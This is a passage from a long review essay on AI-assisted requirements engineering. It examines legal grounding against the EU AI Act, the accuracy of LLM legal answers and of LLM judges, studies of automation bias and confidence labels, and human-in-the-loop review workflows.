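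The citations did work as signals, because the errors would have been much harder to find without them. Anyone with the Act open could check the bias requirement in a minute or two. This is a good argument for source traceability, but traceability helps only people who look up the source.

A grounded tool is also only as current as its copy of the law. A graph built before the July amendment would keep retrieving Article 10(5), and the quoted text would still match the graph. Siqueira de Cerqueira acknowledges that keeping the graph current will take work after the doctoral project ends. Showing the date of the legal text beside each citation would be an easy way to warn users.

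### What 100 per cent coverage measures

For the hospital triage system, the developers report that the 57 requirements covered every applicable article and all seven ethical principles. This coverage is weak evidence that any given requirement is correct.

An article seems to count as covered once at least one requirement is based on it. The bias requirement cites the wrong paragraph of Article 10 but still counts as covering it. All 57 requirements could cite the wrong paragraph of the right article without lowering the score. One requirement can also cover an article that contains several duties, even if the tool has left out the other duties.

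Covering all seven principles is even easier. If the tool had assigned each of the 57 requirements one principle at random, with equal chances, it would have covered all seven about 99.9 per cent of the time. The actual assignments are presumably better than random, but we can't tell this from the coverage score. The score also depends on the 590 alignments that no expert has validated.

The score also depends on what the developers include in the total. The tool doesn't yet handle the Act's transparency duties in Article 50, which apply whatever a system's risk category, or the route by which product-safety law can make a system high-risk. That route could matter to a hospital, because software for emergency triage may count as a medical device. A measure based on the Act also can't reveal needs the Act doesn't cover, such as the nurses' wish for a way to silence false alarms.

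Coverage is more useful when it is below 100 per cent. If the tool reported 95 per cent, the analyst would know that the tool had missed an article and could read it.

### Whether a restated law can be tested

A requirement can cite the right provision and still be of little use to a tester. The triage system's other sample requirement calls for a way for human overseers to intervene or interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or similar procedure". A tester can check that the button exists and that pressing it stops something, but the hospital still has to decide what should happen next. The screen might keep the last ranking of patients or return to order of arrival, and either could be dangerous if staff expected the other.

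The bias requirement is harder to test. It requires "measures to detect, prevent, and mitigate possible biases" that could affect health, rights or equal treatment. It doesn't specify which patients to compare, which metric to use or how large a difference is acceptable, so two testers could examine the same software and reach opposite conclusions.

An analyst could write a testable version, such as a requirement that the system's rates of underestimating urgency for men and women differ by no more than 2 percentage points. A tester could check this with enough patient records. But the Act doesn't specify the 2 points or the comparison, so somebody would have to justify both, just as somebody should have justified the 60 seconds in the invented alarm requirement.

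Technical standards should eventually supply some of the detail, but they are late. The European Union gives their delay as one reason why complying with the Act has been more burdensome than expected. According to AKOS, the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. TERE4AI writes verification criteria for each requirement, but the two samples in the paper omit them, so readers can't see whether the criteria add the missing detail or repeat the law.

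A restated law can still serve as a checklist for the people who write the testable requirements. Its value then depends on whether it is legally accurate and complete.

### How accurate legal answers are now

Both papers on TERE4AI justify the tool by citing *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), which found that language models gave incorrect legal information 58 to 88 per cent of the time. This was a good reason for caution in 2024, but the finding is now out of date because the models have changed and many systems can look up the law before they answer.

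Virgolin and colleagues provide more recent figures for the AI Act itself. They tested three off-the-shelf systems and five that companies or a university had built for the purpose. Experts wrote or reviewed the 110 questions and up to five criteria for judging each answer. An answer was fully correct only if it met every criterion.

| System | Fully correct answers | Expected article or annex cited | Expected sub-provision cited |
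|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval | 89% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89% | 99% | 90% |
| An unnamed search-based model from early 2025 | 71% | 83% | 54% |
| Ansvar AI (purpose-built) | 90% | 99% | 96% |
| Pharos Labs (purpose-built) | 89% | 95% | 94% |
| Lowest-scoring purpose-built system | 63% | 88% | 66% |

The best systems were therefore wrong or incomplete on about one question in ten. Some of these failures are debatable. For two questions, only a clear "no" met the criteria, and "not necessarily" did not. The researchers concede that this may partly reflect the preference of the person who wrote the criteria. In a harder version of the test, they added a long prior conversation and then told each system that its answer might contain hallucinations. GPT-5.5 with retrieval still got 89 per cent fully right, while the version with web search fell to 85 per cent.

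Every system found the right article more often than the right sub-provision. TERE4AI's bias citation likewise has the right article but the wrong paragraph. The systems also tended to cite too much. GPT-5.5 with retrieval gave very roughly one unnecessary reference for each necessary one, which makes citations slower to check and so less useful as signals.

These results don't give an error rate for TERE4AI, because answering a question about the Act is a different task from writing 57 requirements for a hospital. If the error rate were the same, about 6 of the 57 would be wrong or incomplete.

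The results also don't show how much grounding helps, because all three off-the-shelf systems could search or retrieve. They show that a specially built system isn't always better. Only two of the five specially built systems beat all the off-the-shelf ones on the overall score, which also counts speed, brevity and tone. Their lead in correct answers was negligible.

This is a problem for the planned comparison of a model with and without TERE4AI's knowledge graph, because the model without it will rely only on what it learned in training. If the model with the graph does better, that will show that access to the law helps, but simple retrieval or a web search might help just as much. A third group with ordinary retrieval would separate the benefit of the graph from the benefit of having the text.

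The evaluations of accuracy and trust were all still planned when the papers were published in June 2026, and no results appear to have come out by early October.

### A language model as judge

Expert review is slow, so developers often ask a language model to assess what another model has written. Shefa and colleagues tested how well this works for requirements, using five models from Anthropic and five from OpenAI.

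Their main test used 13 requirements for a small robotic device on the International Space Station. Three members of the research team, two of them with decades of experience, independently checked the requirements against seven quality criteria from the International Council on Systems Engineering, then agreed on a single set of answers. The researchers gave each model the requirements, a project description and short definitions of the criteria. Each model assessed the full set 100 times.

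Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the Anthropic models, found a median of 33 per cent of the problems and raised false flags in 11 per cent of the places where the experts saw none. GPT-5 found 47 per cent but raised false flags in 24 per cent of those places. The paper's abstract attributes both the 47 per cent and the 11 per cent to the best Anthropic model, but according to the detailed results no model achieved both.

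The results also varied between runs. With the same requirements and instructions, Opus 4.7 found between 13 and 50 per cent of the problems, depending on the run. In a separate test with GPT-5.4, lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, did not make the assessments consistent. A user who sees only one verdict can't tell whether it came from a good run.

The judge, Opus 4.7, did worst on the problems that matter most for the hospital. It missed a median of 89 per cent of correctness problems, in which a requirement did not accurately represent the need behind it, and missed every necessity problem in all 100 runs. The published rates imply that the 13 requirements contained 30 problems, of which nine concerned correctness and only one concerned necessity. The model therefore missed the same necessity problem 100 times, which is weak evidence about unnecessary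 requirements in general. The evidence on correctness is somewhat stronger.

An invented list of 100 requirements, 30 of them defective, illustrates the consequences for a reviewer. Suppose the judge flags defective requirements at the same rate as the models found problems, and flags sound ones at the models' false-flag rate.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Defective requirements flagged | 10 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
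| Sound requirements flagged | 8 of 70 | 17 of 70 |
| Requirements passed | 82 | 69 |
| Defective requirements among those passed | 20 (24%) | 16 (23%) |

Nearly a quarter of the requirements that pass the check are defective, compared with 30 per cent of the full list. (The mismatched figures in the abstract would give 20 per cent.) With the half-hour review from the earlier examples, which catches 60 per cent of defects, reviewing a requirement was worthwhile before the check if a defect would waste more than about 2.8 hours. After a pass from Opus 4.7, the threshold rises only to about 3.4 hours, so the pass should hardly change what the analyst decides to review.

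If all 30 defects were problems of correctness, such as the made-up alarm threshold, a pass would be even weaker evidence that a requirement is sound. Opus 4.7 would flag about 3 of them and raise no false alarms, so 28 per cent of the requirements that passed would still be defective.

This is only an illustration, because the study's rates are per problem, not per requirement. A requirement can have several problems, and a judge that flagged it for any one of them would catch more defective requirements but also flag more sound ones. The study can't supply rates for whole requirements, because the experts found at least one problem in all 13.

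The models may also do better in other conditions. The researchers used a plain prompt without worked examples, and regard their results as a lower bound. On 20 cruder requirements written by student engineers, GPT-5 found 61 per cent of the problems and its rate of false flags fell to 3 per cent. Newer models are not necessarily better judges. GPT-5.5, released eight months after GPT-5, found only 30 per cent of the problems in the main test.

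Using a model as one of several agents does not remove the weakness, and Shefa and colleagues warn that combining such models may compound their errors. TERE4AI's validation agent uses the same model and graph as the agent that wrote the requirements, so the two are likely to share mistakes.

A language model can judge answers well when it is told exactly what to look for. Virgolin and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to decide whether each answer met the experts' criteria. A person reviewed 50 of its decisions, about half from cases where the model had failed an answer or been inconsistent, and agreed with all 50. The model had given different verdicts on two of the 50 when asked again, so the agreement could have been as low as 48.

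The criteria made the task much easier because the model only had to check each answer against them. But the experts had to know the right answers to write the criteria, and nobody has those answers for requirements that a tool has just generated.

Some useful checks don't need one. A short program could test whether each cited paragraph exists in the current Act and whether the quoted words appear there. Another could compare numbers with the meeting notes, though it would miss the change from "staff" to "duty physician" in the invented triage requirement.

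## How reviewers respond to explanations and confidence labels

A program that flags the 60-second limit in the triage requirement is useful only if the analyst looks at the flag. Citations, explanations and confidence labels are also useful only if the analyst looks at them. Much of the evidence on how people use these signals comes from experiments with film trivia, puzzles, pictures of meals and recordings of heart sounds, so it applies to requirements only by analogy.

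### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. An analyst who accepts a wrong suggestion, such as the invented 90 per cent threshold, makes an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if she doesn't notice that the tool left out the nurses' request for a way to silence false alarms.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely analyse each recommendation along with its explanation, because doing so is hard work. Instead, people decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. Such trust has poor resolution, meaning that it is much the same for good and bad outputs.

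People may also take fluency for competence. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that the mere presence of an explanation can raise trust. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, use "epistemia" for the related tendency to accept a model's output unverified because it is plausible and coherent. They also propose that having a fluent answer available lowers people's threshold for deciding they know enough to respond.

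The right remedy depends on why reviewers don't check. If they are saving effort, quicker checks or a reward for accuracy should help. If polished wording has convinced them that they already know the answer, they may see no reason to check, however much time they have.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as which vehicle a character drives, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, but participants didn't know this.

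In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. When the researchers repeated the experiment with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries now often do in search engines, and the figures without incentives were 35 and 1 per cent.

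People with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones. When they had no incentive to be accurate, they got 9.2 per cent of the questions right, against 27.5 per cent for people without AI. The advice therefore led people to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped, and also led some of them to get questions wrong that they would have got right on their own.

One experiment measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI or incentives, participants' confidence averaged 29.6 and they got 28 per cent of the questions right. With AI, their confidence averaged 75.9 and they got 10 per cent right. The comparison is rough because participants rated how confident they felt, not how likely they were to be right, but that probably doesn't explain a 66-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

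In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining by writing "I don't know". These incentives raised accuracy among people with AI by roughly 6 or 7 percentage points. Where participants could choose whether to see the AI's advice, the incentives also led them to ask for it a little less often. But people with AI and the incentives still declined only 2 to 8 per cent of the questions, compared with 21 to 41 per cent for people with the incentives but no AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, the averages imply that people with AI lost about 38 cents over the six questions and people without it lost about 8 cents, though they would have lost nothing by declining all six.

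The confidence ratings help explain why incentives did so little. Under these payment rules, answering pays when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. People with AI and incentives rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, so answering was reasonable given what they believed. This looks more like mistaking the AI's answer for knowledge than like laziness, though Marcoccia and colleagues leave separating the mechanisms to future work.

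In requirements work, the nearest equivalent of "I don't know" is a note such as "deadline to be confirmed with the nurses". An analyst might well write that if her meeting notes give the deadline only as "quickly". But if she has the tool's draft in front of her, she may feel she already has the deadline.

The experiments can't show that AI advice does net harm in ordinary use, because the researchers arranged for almost all of it to be wrong. When an AI is usually right, people who stop saying "I don't know" may give more right answers. Three more capable models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) all failed the question about the vehicle but were often right on the other five. Participants who copied those answers would probably have scored higher than the 27.5 per cent that people managed alone. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people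 stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right.

### Explanations compared with probabilities

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several ways of helping people judge an AI's answers. In their first experiment, 27 students answered each visual puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation of that answer. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 per cent alone to 49.8 per cent with the AI's answer, but did not improve further with the explanation (48.8 per cent). Their confidence barely changed when the answer appeared, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

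In the second experiment, 100 students solved ten puzzles each. Some worked alone, and the rest had an AI that was wrong on four of the ten. Twenty students saw the AI's answer with an explanation by a language model, and another 20 saw it with the probability that a model gave each option. Cohen and colleagues counted a recovery whenever a student rejected a wrong AI answer and chose the right one. The explanation group recovered in 13 of 80 cases (16.2 per cent) and the probability group in 30 of 80 (37.5 per cent).

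That gap is large, but the evidence that the type of support caused it is weak. The differences in recovery across the four kinds of AI support narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .055). If the type of support made no difference, chance would produce differences this large about once in 18 experiments. The explanations also came from a different model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) than the probabilities (DCNet, a neural network designed for such puzzles). The researchers chose ten puzzles for each condition to keep the AI's accuracy at 60 per cent, so the AI's errors may have been easier to spot in one condition than in another.

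The paper's first version made a stronger claim. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), it was titled "The Persuasion Paradox", and its abstract reported that fluent explanations "systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI". The August 2026 revision concludes instead that the best form of support depends on the task.

The third experiment is the main reason for that conclusion. Eighty students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was wrong on four out of ten, and this time explanations did best.

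| Shown with the AI's answer | Puzzles: followed right answers | Puzzles: recovered from wrong ones | Logic: followed right answers | Logic: recovered from wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the logic questions, students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations got 72.5 per cent right, more than the AI's own 60 per cent. Those who read human experts' explanations got 55.5 per cent right. Those who saw probabilities got 47.0 per cent right and would have done better by copying the AI every time. The paper gives identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy in this experiment, so one of them may be a copying error, but accuracy was also higher with ChatGPT-5's explanations in separate pairwise tests.

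The explanations may have helped on the logic questions because students could compare them with the text of the question. Checking a verbal account of a visual pattern takes more work. The probabilities were also less useful on the logic questions, because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. The two experiments differed in too many ways to show which reason is right.

Even DCNet's uncalibrated probabilities contained information that the students didn't fully use. Cohen and colleagues considered a simple rule that accepts the AI's answer if its top probability is more than 10 percentage points above the next, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. They calculated that this rule would have got 69.5 per cent right, whereas the same 20 students got 60.5 per cent. If confidence labels such as TERE4AI's High, Medium and Low proved accurate, a team could use them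 similarly by deciding in advance which ones require a check.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Some designers try to prevent automation bias by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgement. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. One design made them answer first, another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and a third showed the advice only on request.

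When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice and explanation immediately followed it 64 per cent of the time and chose the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. With the forcing designs, those figures were 48 and 27 per cent. This was an improvement, but people with no AI got 49 per cent of the same questions right. Across all questions, forcing made almost no difference (57 per cent right against 56), which implies that it made participants slightly less accurate when the AI was right. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than the other two.

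A medical trial published in November 2026 tested whether it helps to make a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, and found no benefit. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half judged the recording first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy without warning, from 90 per cent on the first ten recordings to 60 per cent on the next ten, 50 per cent on the third ten and zero on the last ten.

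This comes close to a test of warranted trust, which should fall when a tool becomes less reliable. The physicians' trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy fell from 81 to 58 per cent. Only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned the tool's decline unprompted, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

Judging the recordings before seeing the AI's advice didn't improve physicians' accuracy overall, and in the last block the physicians who did so were less accurate. Every recommendation in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so each mistake meant agreeing with the AI. Physicians who judged first ended up agreeing with it on 48 per cent of the recordings, compared with 35 per cent for those who saw the advice first, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

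The physicians' confidence in their first answers fell during the trial, even though the accuracy of those answers didn't fall significantly. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96 per cent may have led physicians to question themselves instead of the AI, which could explain why they abandoned judgements they had just made in favour of an AI that was failing. The first experiment by Cohen and colleagues fits this explanation. When the AI contradicted them, the students least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the most confident.

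A trial with 24 people in each group doesn't settle the question. In the last block, the researchers also signalled malfunction by pairing each sound with a picture from a different recording, which may have affected the two groups differently. Real tools may also fail less dramatically. The anchoring that Schemmer and colleagues warned of is also a risk, since *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians frequently dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions.

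Having the analyst make a full judgement before she sees the draft would defeat much of the purpose of a drafting tool. In a lighter version, she might just list every number in the meeting notes before opening the draft. If she found none, she would have a reason to question the draft's figures of 60 seconds and 90 per cent. Given the results of the trial with physicians, she might still not act on that reason.

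### The cost of checking

These mixed results make more sense if people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a strategic choice, not an inevitable flaw in human thinking. A person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer or simply accept it, and accepting it takes almost no effort. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes verification easy enough to be worthwhile. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, which would explain why the explanations didn't help.

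Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. On easy mazes, people relied on wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, where finding the exit took much more effort than checking the explanation, explanations reduced this overreliance. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it further, and it also fell when people could earn more money for accuracy.

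Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They compare this to computer science problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to find but are quick to check. Their table of earlier research covers 29 experimental tasks. In the five where they judged that the explanation enabled verification, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores were enough to achieve it without explanations.

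That pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable when the results were already known, which may have influenced their decisions. The law school questions also don't fit the pattern easily. Fok and Weld class written explanations of logical reasoning as not verifiable, yet ChatGPT-5's explanations helped students answer more accurately than the AI itself. Cohen and colleagues had no unaided group on those questions, so they can't show that the students also did better than people working without AI. Fok and Weld do accept that verifiability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader, the task and the explanation. This is sensible, but it makes it harder to predict which explanations will help.

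Faster checking makes more reviews worthwhile. In the earlier example with a 5 per cent defect rate, a half-hour review was worthwhile when a defect would cause more than about 17 hours of extra work. If a quotation from the meeting notes lets the analyst do the same check in two minutes, that threshold falls to a little over one hour. A quick comparison with a quotation will probably catch fewer kinds of defect, but even if it caught only 20 per cent of defects, the threshold would be about 3.3 hours.

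### What is cheap to check in a requirement

For the triage requirement, the effort of checking depends on what the tool displays. The times below are rough guesses.

| What the tool displays | What the analyst can do with it | Likely effort |
|---|---|---|
| The line "alert staff quickly" from the notes | See that it doesn't mention 60 seconds, 90 per cent or the duty physician | A minute |
| A citation to the AI Act | Look up the provision | A minute or two |
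| A sentence explaining that low oxygen is urgent | Ask clinicians whether that justifies 60 seconds | Hours or days |
| "Confidence: high" | Compare it with a record of how often "high" has been right, if one exists | Minutes with a record; otherwise no check is possible |
| A list that omits a way to silence alarms | Ask the ward what is missing | Days, with no guarantee of finding everything |

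A quoted clause lets reviewers check with little effort whether a requirement matches its source. The excerpts that Sivakumar and colleagues' tool attached to its user stories made false stories much easier to find, though they didn't prevent them.

A source check can only partly settle whether a requirement is right. A quotation that fails to support the 60-second limit doesn't prove that the nurses would reject it, just as an invalid path through a maze doesn't prove that there is no way out. A valid path does prove that there is a way out, but a quotation that supports a requirement shows only that somebody said it, and the speaker may have been mistaken or in a minority. Unstated needs are the hardest to check because there is nothing to quote.

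None of these experiments tested requirements, so their percentages can't be applied to analysts. Most of the tasks had a single right answer, and most participants were students or online volunteers with little at stake. The finding most likely to transfer is that an explanation that is hard to check can raise confidence without improving decisions. A polished reason for an invented threshold is hard to check. Analysts may also be slow to notice that a tool has become less reliable, since most of the physicians missed a far steeper decline than an analyst is likely to face.

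Other findings are less likely to transfer. Analysts may be more willing to say "I don't know" than people answering film trivia, because asking stakeholders is part of their job. The experiments also give little basis for choosing between explanations and probabilities for requirements, because which worked better depended on the task.

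## Human-in-the-loop validation of requirements

Developers who promise calibrated trust often rely on human-in-the-loop validation, expecting that a reviewer who must accept, edit or reject every draft will learn how good the tool is. Whether she does depends on which errors she can recognise, how closely she reads, and what feedback she later gets on her decisions.

### From validation to calibrated trust

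The argument from human validation to calibrated trust has three premises:

- **Skill:** the reviewer can tell a wrong requirement from a right one.
- **Attention:** she reads closely enough to use that skill.
- **Feedback:** she learns later whether her judgement was correct.

Skill and attention are enough for a reviewer to make good decisions, and she learns something about the tool from the faults she catches. She needs feedback to learn about the ones she misses.

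In the earlier example, reviewers A and B checked the same 100 requirements, of which 80 were sound. A rejected 10 and B rejected 38. If they judged the tool only by their own decisions, A would think 90 per cent of its output was sound and B would think 62 per cent. Both figures are wrong, and they differ because of the reviewers, since the output was the same. Without feedback, a reviewer who misses most faults will conclude that the tool makes few.

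### Whether reviewers can tell right from wrong

Experienced engineers often disagree about whether a requirement is good. In *AI-Assisted Requirements Engineering* (Levy, Winokur and colleagues, 2026), 21 systems engineers, most with at least eight years' experience, judged 20 requirements for a system that tracks surgical instruments. The share who found a problem ranged from 10 per cent for one requirement to 84 per cent for two others. The published counts imply that an engineer picked at random agreed with the majority about 69 per cent of the time; the lowest possible figure is 50 per cent. The researchers chose these requirements because AI models disagreed about them, so they were probably harder to judge than most.

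Korn and colleagues had a similar problem with the requirements they generated from code. When a second evaluator rated each requirement's appropriateness on a five-point scale, the score matched the first evaluator's only 36 per cent of the time. They had expected one person to be enough to label wording problems, but concluded that this always requires several people.

Much of this disagreement is about wording. Stakeholders are better placed to judge whether a requirement states what they need. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, 26 students and professionals each wrote five requirements for a programming environment and then judged GPT-4o's revisions of them. They generally preferred the revisions, and reported factual or logical errors in only 7 of the 130.

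Six of those seven reports came from the ten most experienced participants, who judged 50 revisions. The other 16 participants judged 80 revisions and reported one error. Nobody checked the revisions independently, so the less experienced group may have seen fewer errors or missed more of them. Several of the six reports could also have come from one person. Still, we would expect this pattern if people need to know a subject well to notice mistakes about it.

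Participants also said that 43 per cent of the revisions added something important that they hadn't mentioned. The researchers take this as a sign that the model surfaced tacit needs, which is plausible, but suggestion could produce the same result. A nurse who reads "within 60 seconds" may agree that a deadline matters and accept the figure too, even if she had no figure in mind before.

The premise that reviewers have the necessary skill therefore depends on who does the reviewing. An analyst can judge the wording fairly well and a nurse can judge the need, but a workflow that sends every draft to the analyst misses the nurse's judgment. Dąbrowski and colleagues conclude that people must supervise a model more closely when it writes requirements than when it sorts or links them, because generated text is more likely to contain unsupported content. Generated requirements are also harder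 to supervise, because the reviewer may have no source to check them against.

### Whether they read closely enough

Even a skilled reviewer can approve a bad draft because of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of this bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A compulsory review screen could therefore make people more careful or turn approval into a habit. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a systematic review of clinical decision support in which the harm from wrong advice depended partly on how the software presented that advice and how much effort users put into verifying it.

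*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which a model links each code change to the issue it resolves and the programmer confirms the link. If the programmer approves a wrong link without checking it, later stages summarise the change in the wrong context and assign it to reviewers with the wrong expertise. Because a human approved the link, nobody has an obvious reason to go back and check it.

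The same paper cites a study in which developers readily accepted AI suggestions at first but kept only 52 per cent of them. This is somewhat reassuring for programming, because developers changed their minds after working with the code. But an analyst can't run a requirement to see whether it works, so she has fewer chances to change her mind.

### Slow and partial feedback

A defective requirement often surfaces only months after the review, when testers or users try the finished feature. Suppose the delay is six months, and an update again cuts the share of sound requirements from 80 to 60 per cent. In the earlier model, the reviewer could see the tool's current performance, and most of her excess trust disappeared within four weeks. If she learns only from defects that surface later, her trust doesn't start to fall until month seven. If the vendor updates the tool every four months, she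 will always be learning about a version she no longer uses.

The feedback is also incomplete. Reviewer A accepted 90 requirements, 14 of them defective. If 4 of the 14 are found in the first year, she would estimate that about 4 per cent of the requirements she accepted were defective, when the true figure is about 16 per cent. She will rarely learn that a requirement she rejected was sound, because nobody builds it. She may not hear about the defects that are found, either, because a bad alarm threshold, for example, may be reported to a ward manager who has never met her.

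Asking stakeholders sooner would shorten the delay. The participants who judged GPT-4o's revisions had written the originals in the same session, so an analyst sitting with them would have had an answer within minutes. This works when stakeholders can recognise a need by reading it, but not when a threshold seems reasonable in a meeting and turns out to be wrong on the ward.

### The acceptance-criteria assistant

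The prototype in *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* closely follows this kind of workflow. It drafts acceptance criteria for a user story, and no draft becomes final until the user submits it.

| Step | What happens | What the reviewer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | She pastes a user story, builds one with a form, or has the system turn a plain requirement into candidate stories | A fixed text to judge the criteria against |
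| Retrieve (optional) | The software finds similar examples and adds them to the prompt | A view of material the models may have copied |
| Generate | Up to four models draft criteria, which appear side by side | Differences that may reveal a guess |
| Decide | She selects criteria, then accepts, edits or regenerates them | Control over the content |
| Submit | She submits the final version | A clear point at which she takes a decision |
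| Log | The software records the settings, drafts, selections, edits and final version | Little directly, though researchers can study her decisions |

The retrieved examples come from a collection of user stories and acceptance criteria from various domains, not from the project's own documents. The software searches this collection by comparing words, giving more weight to rare ones. For the triage alert, it might retrieve a bank's criterion that customers receive fraud warnings within 60 seconds. If a model then drafted a 60-second limit for the hospital, the example could help the reviewer see where the number probably came from, but she could also mistake it for evidence that the limit is right for the hospital. The researchers acknowledge that the examples are not authoritative evidence about any particular project.

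The four models are FLAN-T5-Large, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3. If they proposed deadlines of 60 seconds, two minutes and five minutes, the reviewer would have good reason to suspect that the user story contained no deadline. The researchers suggest that such differences may show where people should look more closely, but they haven't tested this yet. Agreement is harder to interpret. Because all the models receive the same user story, they may fill the same gap with the same conventional figure, and a reviewer could mistake their matching guesses for confirmation.

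Comparing the drafts also takes more reading. In the researchers' banking example, the final version kept two similar criteria about updating an account balance after a transaction. The researchers use this to illustrate that a submitted list can still be redundant or ambiguous.

None of the reviewer's three options lets her say that the information she needs isn't on the screen. Regenerating the alarm threshold produces another guess, because the model still has no information from the nurses. *A Multi-Agent RAG Framework for Regulatory Compliance Checking of Software Requirements* (Das, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that handles this better. It checks requirements against data protection law and lets experts accept a finding, reject it, or escalate it to a specialist, but requires a short written reason each time. In the hospital, an analyst could escalate the 90 per cent threshold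 to a clinician, and having to write a reason might make her notice that she doesn't have one.

The assistant's developers call it a platform for studying validation. They have not yet reported results, and they do not claim that it makes acceptance criteria more accurate. They say that submission makes a decision visible but does not prove that the criteria are correct or that stakeholders agree. The acceptance rate in the log can also be misleading, because a reviewer can discard most of the criteria and then record "accept" for the rest.

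Of the three premises, the assistant may help with attention, by making people stop and decide, and slightly with skill, by showing alternatives. It gives no feedback, because the log doesn't record which criteria later proved wrong. A company could fix this by linking the log to its defect reports, so that reviewers learn which of their approvals led to defects.

### When the model gets the feedback

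The assistant was developed from the Human-AI Requirements Engineering Synergy Model (HARE-SM), which Abbasi and colleagues proposed in 2025. The model's principles are human validation, trust calibration, explainability and bias mitigation. Its phases are elicitation, analysis, validation and continuous learning. In the continuous learning phase, the AI learns from people's feedback and project outcomes.

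The feedback in HARE-SM thus goes to the AI. Its version of trust calibration likewise adjusts the tool to its users instead of correcting their beliefs about it. Better feedback may well improve the tool's drafts, but it also makes the tool's reliability change more often, so users have to keep revising how much they trust it. The planned trial with an engineering team would record "trust calibration", but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers would measure it.

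Korn and colleagues tried a feedback loop of this kind. Their tool generated requirements in batches of ten, an evaluator labelled them, and the tool added the labelled requirements to the prompt as examples for the next batch. The evaluators' ratings rose slightly over four batches, but the trend was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.6), and four batches are too few to show much either way.

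The researchers warn that each evaluator's biases accumulate in such a loop. If an analyst approved requirements with invented thresholds, these would become examples for the model, which would then produce more like them. She could approve a growing share of the model's output while the requirements got worse. In the student project, 7 per cent of the supposedly clean requirements in one evaluator's set had wording problems, compared with 41 per cent in another's. Accumulated bias may explain the difference, but the sets also came from randomly chosen parts of the code, and in the other project the range was only 26 to 33 per cent.

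Das and colleagues give a more convincing example of human feedback. An early version of their tool failed to flag the requirement "User passwords will be stored and transmitted" for not mentioning encryption. The researchers worked out that the prompt was too general, and after they added an explicit instruction to look for encryption, the tool flagged the requirement. Anyone can inspect a correction like this and disagree with it, which is much harder with hundreds of accept and reject labels. However, the second run shows only that the tool can now handle the case that prompted the correction.

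### An experiment with novice inspectors

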